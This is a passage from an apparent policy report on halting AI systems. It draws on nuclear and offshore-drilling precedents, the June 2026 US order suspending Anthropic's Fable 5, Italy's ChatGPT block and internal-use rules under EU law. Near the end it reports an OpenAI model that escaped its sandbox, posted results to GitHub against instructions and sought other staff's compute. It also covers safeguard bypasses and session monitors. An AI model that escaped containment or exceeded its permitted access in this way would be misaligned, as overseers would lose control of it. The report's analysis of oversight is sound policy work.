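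Cold shutdown is a safe state, a condition in which a stopped system causes no further harm. The EU AI Act's stop button for high-risk systems must bring them to a halt "in a safe state", but Perez points out that the Act's drafters did not settle what counts as one. He classes stopping a process plant as a sequenced shutdown, in which operators must take steps in the right order, and stopping an escalator as a simple stop that anyone can trigger with a button.

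Stopping a training run is more like stopping an escalator than a reactor. Once the chips stop computing, nothing comparable to decay heat remains, and the latest checkpoint is an inert file. An AI agent is harder to stop safely, because it may have changed only half of a database or started a program on another machine that keeps running without it. A drafter who wanted an agent left in a safe state would have to define that state, for instance by requiring the developer to end every process the agent started and cancel the passwords and access keys it was using.

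### The deepwater drilling moratorium, 2010

On 20 April 2010 a blowout at BP's Macondo well destroyed the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 workers. Oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico until July. At the end of May the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, suspended deepwater drilling for six months. In a notice to the industry, his department barred new wells in water deeper than 500 feet and stopped work on 33 wells that companies were already drilling. It also stopped issuing permits for new deepwater wells, so Salazar combined a halt order with a refusal to issue permits.

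The suspension did not apply to production. Companies kept pumping oil from existing deepwater wells and maintaining them, and BP continued drilling the relief wells it needed to seal Macondo. Crews on the rigs covered by the halt had to continue to the next safe point and secure the well before leaving, because a half-drilled well can reach rock that holds oil and gas under high pressure. As at Peach Bottom, the authority had to describe the condition in which the activity should end.

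Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply vessels for the rigs, and other companies that did not drill sued in federal court in New Orleans. On 22 June Judge Martin Feldman granted a preliminary injunction against the moratorium. He found that the department had not explained how the failure of one rig justified stopping all the others, or why it had set the threshold at 500 feet. "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" he asked. It also hurt the department's case that several engineers who had reviewed its safety report objected that the report made them appear to support the moratorium.

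The injunction had little practical effect. Salazar announced the same day that he would issue a new order, so companies had little reason to restart rigs they might soon have to stop again. On 12 July he replaced the May moratorium with one that he justified more fully and defined by equipment instead of depth. It covered drilling from floating facilities and any other drilling that used a blowout preventer (a stack of valves meant to seal a well in an emergency) on the seabed. Most of the same rigs stayed idle. Feldman later held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him in 2012 because his injunction had barred enforcement of the May moratorium but had not forbidden a new one.

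The case shows a weakness in halts that cover a whole class of activity. The NRC had evidence about the company it shut down, and the US aviation regulator had evidence about the 737 MAX it grounded. Salazar had evidence about one well and had to generalize from it to 33 others. An order that stopped all frontier training because of one developer's incident would face the same objection, so its drafter would need evidence that the other developers share the fault.

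Salazar lifted the second moratorium on 12 October 2010, several weeks early. Companies still had to satisfy new safety rules, so his department did not approve a new well of the suspended type until the end of February 2011. Because drilling a well requires a permit, the halt continued for more than four months after the order ended.

Estimates of the moratorium's economic losses came from people with a stake in the argument. Joseph Mason, an economist at Louisiana State University, forecast that the Gulf region would lose about 8,000 jobs and $2.1 billion in output, in a study sponsored by the American Energy Alliance, which campaigns for oil and gas production. The Interior Department had expected the moratorium to put about 23,000 jobs at risk. In September a federal interagency report estimated that it might temporarily reduce Gulf Coast employment by 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. This estimate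 was lower partly because rig operators had kept more of their workers than expected. The administration had an interest in a low figure, but the bottom of its range was about the same as Mason's forecast.

Salazar's order applied only to American waters, so floating rigs could leave and work elsewhere. That summer, the drilling contractor Diamond Offshore sent its *Ocean Endeavor* to Egypt and its *Ocean Confidence* to the Republic of Congo.

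### Why the orders held, and what AI lacks

Both halts were enforceable largely because of physical and legal facts that predated the orders. The table compares these facts with those at the places where a frontier model is trained and stored.

| Feature | Reactor | Deepwater rig | Data centre used for training | Model file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed site | Yes | For months at a time; it can then move abroad | Yes | No |
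| Licence | For the plant and for each operator | A lease, plus a permit for each well | Permits for construction and power, none for training | None |
| Inspectors on the spot | Resident at the plant | Regular visits, usually by helicopter | None with a duty to check training | Nowhere to send them |
| Physical sign of operation | Hot coolant and electricity on the grid | The rig is over the well and its drill is turning | Power use and heat, which do not identify the task | None while stored |
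| Hard to copy or hide | Yes | Yes | Yes, for large clusters of chips | No |

A data centre looks like a promising target by this standard. It is a large building with a heavy electricity supply, and a company could not move tens of thousands of chips overnight without someone noticing. An authority could probably shut down the whole building and confirm the shutdown from the power meter.

Compliance with a halt order is harder to check at a data centre than at a reactor because a data centre does many things. If Unit 3 had been producing power, the NRC would have known which activity was under way. A data centre drawing its usual power might be training the forbidden model, training another one or answering customers' questions. An order to stop one training run leaves the rest of the building working, so the regulator can't rely on power use, the clearest physical sign, and has to use records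 of what each group of chips is doing. An inspector on site would need access to those records and the skill to interpret them.

For frontier developers, the lack of a licence may matter more than the lack of inspectors. Philadelphia Electric replaced its senior managers and rebuilt its nuclear division because it could not sell power from Peach Bottom until the NRC agreed. The company bore the burden of proof for two years, and the NRC could keep the plant shut by withholding approval. The agency also fined most of the operators and considered revoking their individual licences. A frontier developer that receives a halt order today has no comparable licence to win back. The government would have to defend the order for as long as it lasted, and the developer could resume without approval once the order expired or a court struck it down.

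When rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, the danger went with them. A rig drilling off Egypt cannot spill oil in the Gulf, so the halt protected the Gulf even when the rig kept drilling elsewhere. But a model that moves to a data centre abroad can still serve users in the country it left, or attack computers there, so an order that drove a developer overseas might reduce the authority's control without reducing the risk.

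The model file has none of the features in the table. The NRC knew where Peach Bottom was and Salazar could count the rigs he was halting, but an official who wants to halt a model first has to find out which machines hold it and who controls them.

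## Cutting off public access through apps and APIs

A developer controls the servers behind its apps and API, directly or through a cloud company, so an official knows whom to order to cut users off, and the developer can do it in minutes. Specifying which users should lose access is much harder.

### How a company switches off a hosted model

A request to a hosted model passes several checks before it reaches the model. The customer's software sends the company's servers text, the name of the model it wants, and a secret key that identifies the account. A program called a gateway uses the key to check whether the account may use that model. Smaller AI systems called classifiers may then examine the text for forbidden subjects. The request then goes to the chips that hold the model's weights in memory. The company can refuse a request at any of these points by changing a setting, which leaves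 the weights in place.

| What the company disables | How it picks the requests to refuse | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | By the model's name | Nobody gets through, and any customer can confirm it | Every legitimate user loses access |
| A region | By internet address or billing country | It matches the territory that the authority governs | Users can appear to be somewhere else |
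| An account or group of accounts | By key or login | Other customers notice nothing | The company must know who is behind each account |
| A kind of request | By a classifier's reading of the text | The model stays useful for everything else | Classifiers miss some dangerous requests and block some harmless ones |

Disabling a model is the best choice when the model itself is dangerous and officials cannot say who might misuse it. Blocking accounts makes sense when the abuser is known. The company can also block everyone except approved customers, without needing to know anything about the people it blocks.

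Blocking a kind of request causes the least disruption if the danger is confined to one subject. Claude Fable 5 worked this way from its first day. When its safeguards blocked a question, Anthropic sent it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. But users can look for wording that gets past the classifier, and one such case led to the US government's order in June 2026.

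### The order of 12 June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, to selected partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected. Two days after the release, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a reseller of its models, told officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted the administration. Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback, according to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, which relays reporting by Politico.

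Officials spent much of Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time at which a formal order arrived. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) reproduces the notice that Amazon's cloud business posted for its customers and gives the time it was posted. The most precise record of the shutdown is in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) by Simon Willison, a programmer who ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute until it stopped replying.

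| Time on 12 June (US Eastern) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | Officials tell Anthropic by phone that it has 90 minutes to take both models down | Axios, from a source at Anthropic |
| 5:21 p.m. | A letter from the Commerce Department arrives | Anthropic |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon posts a notice that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access | Pingoru |
| 9:57 p.m. | Fable 5 still replies normally through Anthropic's API | Willison |
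| 9:59 p.m. | The API returns an error and recommends Opus 4.8 | Willison |

Anthropic let the 90-minute deadline pass, and nobody has reported any legal basis for the demand made by phone. The company shut the model off more than four and a half hours after the letter and about nine hours after the call. The shutoff itself seems to have been quick, since Willison's script got a normal reply and then an error a minute later. He tested only one account, so other customers may have lost access somewhat earlier or later. The rest of the delay presumably went to talks, legal advice and coordination with the cloud platforms. The nine-hour delay was tolerable because the concern was future misuse rather than an attack in progress.

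Officials spent part of the day trying to reach the right person at Anthropic. They told Politico that the company's staff had first said that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called this "absolutely false". A person close to the company said Amodei joined the talks about 75 minutes after officials first contacted him. A law could avoid this kind of dispute by requiring each developer to name someone who can carry out an order at any hour.

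### Why a ban on foreigners became a ban on everyone

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get an individual licence before giving any "foreign person" anywhere in the world access to either model, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaches. The letter did not order a shutdown, but it worked as a halt order because the new requirement took effect at once and Anthropic had no licences.

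Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the legal category of "foreign person" excludes lawful permanent residents of the United States but includes companies incorporated abroad. The category also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for everyone because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An email address and a payment card do not establish citizenship. Checking every account holder's passport would not have solved the problem for the API, because a business that builds Fable 5 into its own product sends requests on behalf of users Anthropic never deals with. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client advisory, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), points out that such requests can also come from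 internal tools and autonomous agents. One foreign contractor using a customer's software might have put Anthropic in breach.

The order therefore took the models away from American users whom the government had not said it wanted to cut off. Officials could have avoided this by giving Anthropic time to build identity checks, though the models would have stayed available in the meantime. They could also have named the customers who could keep access, as they did two weeks later.

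### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. He did not say which uses he feared. Officials and their allies gave other reasons through the press. Nolan (2026) lists Amazon's warning, fears about cyberattacks and concerns about unauthorised Chinese access. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, claimed that the bypass could make a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) also reports a complaint that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity.

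Anthropic answered that the bypass was narrow. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit them. The company later found in tests that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. If these results are right, people could still get the same help from other models after Fable 5 was cut off.

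These are the company's own tests, but some outsiders agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had seen the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

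The two sides were partly arguing about different risks. Anthropic focused on one particular bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, while officials seem to have worried about the abilities those safeguards block. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. The company also expects someone to eventually find a universal bypass that unlocks a wide range of these abilities, so a cautious official could reasonably take the first small bypass as a warning.

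That reasoning applies too broadly, to any strong model that depends on safeguards. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer "would essentially halt all new model deployments." Officials had no agreed measure of how serious a bypass must be before they act. After the episode, Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, began drafting one. It would score a bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Developers would be writing much of the test for halting their own products, so a regulator would want to set the thresholds itself.

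*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers also saw the June order as further political punishment of Anthropic. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused the Pentagon's contract terms, and in March the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. The government could have answered these critics with published findings, but it released none.

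### Whether using a model counts as an export

The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The department does not have to consult the public first. According to Just Security, it has used these notices fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Bloomberg published the Anthropic letter on 16 June, which allowed outsiders to examine its legal basis.

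Lutnick cited two provisions. One is a rule on military-intelligence users from listed countries, including China and Russia, so it fits poorly with a ban covering Canadians and Germans. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. Both provisions apply only if there is an export to control.

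A person in Paris who types a question to a model in Virginia may not be receiving an export at all. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that the controls might cover:

- **The weights.** They are the clearest example of controlled technology, but they never leave the company's servers when customers use an API. A control on weights would affect only the foreign staff who work with them.
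- **Dangerous outputs.** Export rules define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, so instructions for a cyberweapon might qualify. This could justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not hold such outputs back.
- **Access to the running model.** Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American software over the internet. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them to remote access.

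Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the government's case plausible on its face, but the *Harvard Law Review* essay is more sceptical. Export rules treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but in 2016 the department stated that potential access alone is not a release. On that reading, answering a user's question does not release the model.

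The government's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival collects a model's answers in bulk and trains its own model on them. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay responds that the same rules exempt compiled software from this part of the controls, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it.

No court has decided whether the department's letter was lawful. *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (The Star, 2026) reports that Legion, a litigation software company, sued the government on 23 June. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. The department could therefore send a similar letter to another developer, which would have to comply at once, as Anthropic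 did, or risk prosecution to test the letter's legality.

### What the order left running

The letter covered two models. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, kept working, as did rivals such as GPT-5.5. The controls applied to exports and transfers, so they did not prevent Anthropic from training. Nobody required Anthropic to delete the weights of Fable 5, which remained ready for use.

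It is less clear whether Anthropic's American staff kept using the models. The letter's terms allowed citizens and permanent residents to continue using both. Anthropic announced that it was removing access for all users but did not specify whether that included its American employees. Some internal use probably continued, because the company spent the following weeks building and testing a new safeguard for Fable 5, which would be hard to do without running the model. The effect on foreign staff is clearer. Axios reports that the company felt it immediately because many of its foreign-born workers need the models. Rozenshtein warned that such a control might keep out some of the researchers best able to fix the fault.

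The shutdown could not undo what users had already done, so anyone who had used Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities between 9 and 12 June kept the results. But Anthropic could look through past requests for misuse, because it had made 30-day retention of customer data a condition of using the model.

Public access stopped almost completely, and for more people than the letter required. The order did less to prevent cyberattacks. If Anthropic's tests are sound, attackers could get the same help elsewhere. The public lost the chance to find a larger hole in Fable 5's safeguards.

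### Cloud platforms and dependent customers

Anthropic also sells its models through cloud companies, and it had to cut off access there too. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces Amazon's explanation that Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models for all users in all regions. Microsoft's Foundry platform and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot also lost Fable 5, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026). The government had written only to Anthropic, and the cloud companies followed Anthropic's instructions. This worked because Anthropic wanted to comply. If a developer refused, officials might have to go to the cloud companies directly.

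Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Most of them could switch to Opus 4.8, but some tasks in progress when the model went down failed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls the blackout "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers and early adopters.

Businesses that had built the model into their own software had more work to do. Greenberg Traurig advised them to look for Fable 5 in unexpected places, because some tools adopt the newest model automatically. A substitute model could need fresh testing and might breach a company's promises to its customers or the rules of its industry. Legion, which employed developers in Canada, had been building Fable 5 into products that draft and manage legal cases, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

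The harm was probably limited because the model was only three days old and a close substitute was available. A sudden cut-off would do far more damage to a hospital or bank that had relied on a model for a year and had no tested replacement. Officials could reduce this harm by acting before release, when nobody depends on the model yet. If they have to act later, the order could let a short list of essential users keep access for a few days while they switch.

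### How access returned

On Friday 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed off, even though that version had more safeguards. This makes sense if the main concern was who could use the model. Anthropic knew each organisation that received Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

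Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in the Amazon report. The company says it blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding requests than before. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

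Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. In a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to an evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted to the wrong users. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own apps and API on 1 July, after just under 19 days without public access, and promised to bring it back on the cloud platforms as soon as it could. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that it was working on Amazon's service the same day.

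Officials had told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns, but they published no criteria. Shortly before the restrictions ended, Wingrove and Metz wrote that it was unclear what the company had to do. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, joint research and a share of its computing power. It is not known whether officials demanded any of this in return for lifting the restrictions.

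The way the halt ended does not fit well with the broader justification for it. The new classifier closed one gap but left the underlying model as capable as before. If the danger was Mythos-level ability behind imperfect safeguards, most of it remained on 1 July. Anthropic's tests suggest that the gap itself posed little danger from the start.

### Italy's territorial stop, 2023

Italy had tried a halt limited to one country three years earlier. On 30 March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models, did not tell people about this, and did not check users' ages. It was also concerned about a ChatGPT data leak ten days earlier. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done, and faced a fine of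 up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Garante announced the order on 31 March, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for users in Italy that day. OpenAI could comply this quickly because a user's location is much easier to identify than their nationality. An internet address usually shows which country a request comes from, so OpenAI did not need to check identity documents.

The same method made the block easy to avoid. Users could connect through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country. Microsoft's Bing search engine, which used an OpenAI model, remained available in Italy. An Italian developer set up a substitute called PizzaGPT, which used OpenAI's API. The order concerned the processing of Italians' data, and OpenAI responded by closing one product in Italy. Models OpenAI had trained on such data kept running everywhere else.

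*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared the output of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two business days after Italy's block on ChatGPT and then recovered, while interest in tools for getting round the block rose sharply. A larger study by the same economists in 2024 found that less experienced programmers produced more and better work for a short time, while experienced ones became slower at routine tasks. These mixed results weaken the evidence that the block hurt users, but there is fairly good evidence that users found ways round it.

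The Garante was more open than the Commerce Department about how the halt could end. In April it published a list of requirements and gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet most of them. OpenAI explained its use of data more fully, gave Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks. The order stopped ordinary use of one app almost at once and led OpenAI to change its practices, but determined Italians still reached the models. A developer that responded to a European Commission withdrawal request with the same kind of block would leave the same gaps.

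### The GPT-5.6 delay, 2026

At the US administration's request, OpenAI delayed public access to GPT-5.6. On 26 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline, the company announced that it would first give a preview to selected partners approved by the government, then make the model more widely available in the following weeks. It released the model generally on 9 July.

The request was not binding. Perez traces the government's leverage to voluntary agreements on model testing that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with a US government institute, now CAISI, in August 2024. He also notes that OpenAI complied under protest. The government had just taken a competitor's best model off the market, so OpenAI's consent was probably less free than the agreements imply. A person familiar with the Anthropic order had told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime" because companies would no longer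 defy the White House.

The delay limited public access better than either of the other two stops. Nobody had built a product on GPT-5.6, so no customer lost a service. OpenAI was serving only an approved list, so it did not have to work out who its users were, and officials did not have to hurry to prevent misuse. But there was no order for OpenAI to challenge and no published reason that outsiders could assess.

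The delay also depended on the government knowing about the model before its release. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a request to limit the rollout to vetted partners. The request concerned OpenAI's customers and gave officials no control over what OpenAI's own staff did with the model during the delay.

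## Stopping use inside the developer

A developer can switch a model off for its own employees with much the same settings it uses for customers. But an order to do so is harder to target and verify than one covering customers, because the company holds nearly all the evidence and the model may be doing part of the company's engineering. During the delay in June 2026, anyone could see that the public did not have GPT-5.6, but outsiders had no comparable way to see what OpenAI's staff were doing with it.

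### What outsiders cannot see

Simon Willison could time the withdrawal of Fable 5 to the minute because he was a customer and could test access with a script. Nobody outside the company can run that test on a model that only its staff use. Employees would notice a shutdown, but the logs of who ran the model, and for what, are on the company's own servers.

According to Perez, customers such as banks, hospitals and airlines often encounter an AI system's failures before the company that built the model does. When a developer uses its own model internally, there is no separate customer to report them. Aviation and rail regulators also rely on information from the companies they regulate, but Perez points out that they have institutions for questioning it and AI regulators do not. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside the company.

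The model itself may handle some of the evidence. Anthropic's safety policy warns that once models automate AI research, they might do much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments and might also be good at obscuring evidence. The policy therefore asks for very high standards of evidence, which Perez considers a poor answer to a system that can tamper with the evidence.

An order also has to define internal use, and definitions differ. According to Pistillo's legal commentary *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), Meta counts only models available exclusively to its own personnel, while the researchers Ashwin Acharya and Oscar Delaney also include models that a few outside experts can use with the company's permission. If the order used Meta's definition, a company could take a model outside the order by giving one partner access.

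Internal use often starts before the model is finished. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 for provisional use during the late stages of training, and OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. A halt order should cover every saved version, because an order that named only the finished model would leave staff free to use a snapshot from the week before.

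### How far developers rely on their own models

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads.

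These figures come from Anthropic, which used its own models to rate who led the research. The share of code is also an imperfect measure of dependence, since a person may have decided what the code should do and checked the result.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". The company uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. This claim, too, is based on the company's own measurements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a human to intervene.

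How much a halt would disrupt a developer depends on which models it covers. If an order covered only the newest internal model, staff could go back to the latest public one. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in May 2026 that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones. On that estimate, this order would set the developer's tools back by roughly two months. An order covering all of its models would take away the system that writes most of its code.

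Officials would probably have to allow some use of even the dangerous model, because engineers need to run it to find out why it misbehaves and whether a repair works. An order could permit this by naming the people, machines and purpose, though each exception gives the company another term to interpret in its own favour.

### Whether EU law covers internal use

The European Commission's strongest power over general-purpose models is to restrict, withdraw or recall them from the EU market. If a company has never offered its model to anyone else, the Commission would first have to show that the AI Act applies to it. Pistillo describes whether it does as an open question.

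The Act applies to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU. An internal coding assistant used by staff in a Paris office therefore probably falls under the Act. For general-purpose AI models, however, the Act mentions only placing them on the market.

Recital 97 addresses the gap. A recital is part of a law's preamble, so it helps courts interpret the rules but cannot override them. This one contains material for both sides:

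- A provider's obligations begin once it has placed the model on the market.
- The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development and prototyping before that point.
- If a company builds its own model into its own AI system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
- The obligations do not apply if the company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

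Pistillo's main argument for coverage relies on the rule about building a model into a system. Staff usually use a model through a system that has access to code, files and computing power. Under the recital, the model counts as being on the market once the company puts that system into service. He adds that the opposite reading would be odd because the Act would cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models and exempt the most capable ones.

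He also considers a broader argument, that making a model available for the company's own business counts as placing it on the market. He is less confident in this argument because it would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

The main argument against coverage is that the Act does not mention putting models into service, though it easily could have. A company could also rely on two exemptions. One covers research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. The other covers systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development.

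Pistillo reads the scientific exemption narrowly. On his reading, a general-purpose model that staff also use for legal work or ordinary programming would not qualify, because it has more than one purpose. The Act does not define scientific research, so he draws on the EU's chemicals law, which separates small-scale experiments under controlled conditions from research that develops or scales up a product. By analogy, a model that researchers train to behave deceptively in order to study deception would be exempt, while an agent that improves the company's next product would not. The analogy is reasonable, but a court need not accept it.

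The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) take a position between the two readings. According to the law firm Freshfields, one of their examples of placing a model on the market is internal use that is essential to what the company supplies to others or that affects the rights of people in the EU. Pistillo cites this example in support of coverage but quotes only the words "used for internal processes". The omitted conditions matter because the exception in recital 97 covers internal use that meets neither of them. The guidelines will guide enforcement but are not legally binding, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

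The table applies these arguments to four kinds of internal use.

| Internal use | Best argument that the Act applies | Best argument that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code for a product on sale in the EU | The model is essential to providing the product | Engineers could write the code without it |
| Screening job applications from people in the EU | The use affects people's rights | Weak, because the exception requires that nobody's rights are affected |
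| Helping to develop the next model | The company has put a system containing the model into service | The company uses the model only for research and development before release |
| Studying deception in a model trained for that purpose | Weak, unless the company also uses the model for something else | Scientific research is the model's sole purpose |

A company that reports its model writes most of its code will find it hard to argue that the model is not essential to its products. The third row is the most contested and probably the most important, since a halt to internal use would often aim to stop a model from speeding up the development of its successor.

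Geography limits the power further. The Act applies only if there is some connection with the EU, such as staff there who use the system or, for systems developed and run abroad, output used there. A developer could weaken the connection by keeping the model and its results away from its European offices. Even if the Commission won the legal argument, an order under the Act might stop the model's use in Paris but not in San Francisco.

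Companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice promise in Measure 4.2 to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if the risks are acceptable, and the code's definition of "use" includes the company's own use. Their reports to the AI Office must also describe how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But the code helps companies comply with the AI Act, so the dispute over models that never leave the company could arise here too.

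The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced ones. Officials may therefore learn of a powerful model while it is still internal. However, the Commission says its first choice is technical discussions with providers, and it plans to use its formal powers where discussions are not enough. A disputed power that comes after such discussions is poorly suited to an urgent halt.

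American law is clearer about internal use but gives officials less power. California's SB 53 expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, but it doesn't authorise anyone to stop that use. The FRONTIER Act would create that power if Congress passed it. The June 2026 order against Anthropic affected internal use only by barring the company's foreign staff from it.

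### OpenAI's pause of its long-horizon model

The best record of a halt to internal use comes from OpenAI, which stopped voluntarily. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture about distances between points. OpenAI then gave some staff limited, monitored access and saw the model do things that tests before deployment had not revealed.

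Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. The new model often kept looking for a way around those limits. In one test, it was told to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but it got out of the sandbox and posted them on the public site GitHub.

OpenAI paused internal access. It turned the failures it had seen into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows entire sessions, because a series of individually acceptable actions can lead to a result nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause the session and alert the employee, who can then let the work continue.

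OpenAI tested the new safeguards by rerunning a small set of earlier tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, including a failed attempt to access other employees' computing resources without a good reason. An outside inspector might have rated that attempt as more serious. OpenAI acknowledged that the reruns were an imperfect test because the model does not repeat the same actions every time.

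OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before publishing its account on 20 July 2026 and reported no serious circumvention since then. It did not disclose when the pause began or how long it lasted.

The pause stopped employees from using the model for their work, but OpenAI still had to run it to retrain it and test the safeguards. An order that banned all inference would have blocked this repair, but one that banned only "deployment" would have allowed any amount of testing. A model can also affect the outside world during an evaluation, as happened in the test that ended on GitHub.

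### The August limits on Astra

OpenAI's response to Astra in August 2026 was narrower. The company stopped only the internal activities that did not meet its stricter security controls, and it continued work on the model in isolated test environments with restricted network and tool access.

OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable, and it also paused some training. AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that customers began getting access on 3 September, less than four weeks after OpenAI announced the limits.

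OpenAI could argue that its safety policy did not yet commit it to a complete halt to development, because it had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. The condition for resuming is also modest, since OpenAI only has to specify the safeguards and judge for itself whether they are good enough.

An official could copy either of OpenAI's methods. Withdrawing a model from all staff is easier to check, because any ordinary use after the deadline is a breach. Restricting the model to activities that meet a security standard causes less disruption and lets safety testing continue, but an inspector would have to check whether each activity met it. The inspector would also have to trust the isolated environment, and OpenAI's long-horizon model had already found a way out of one.

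### Why stopping the model may not stop the agent

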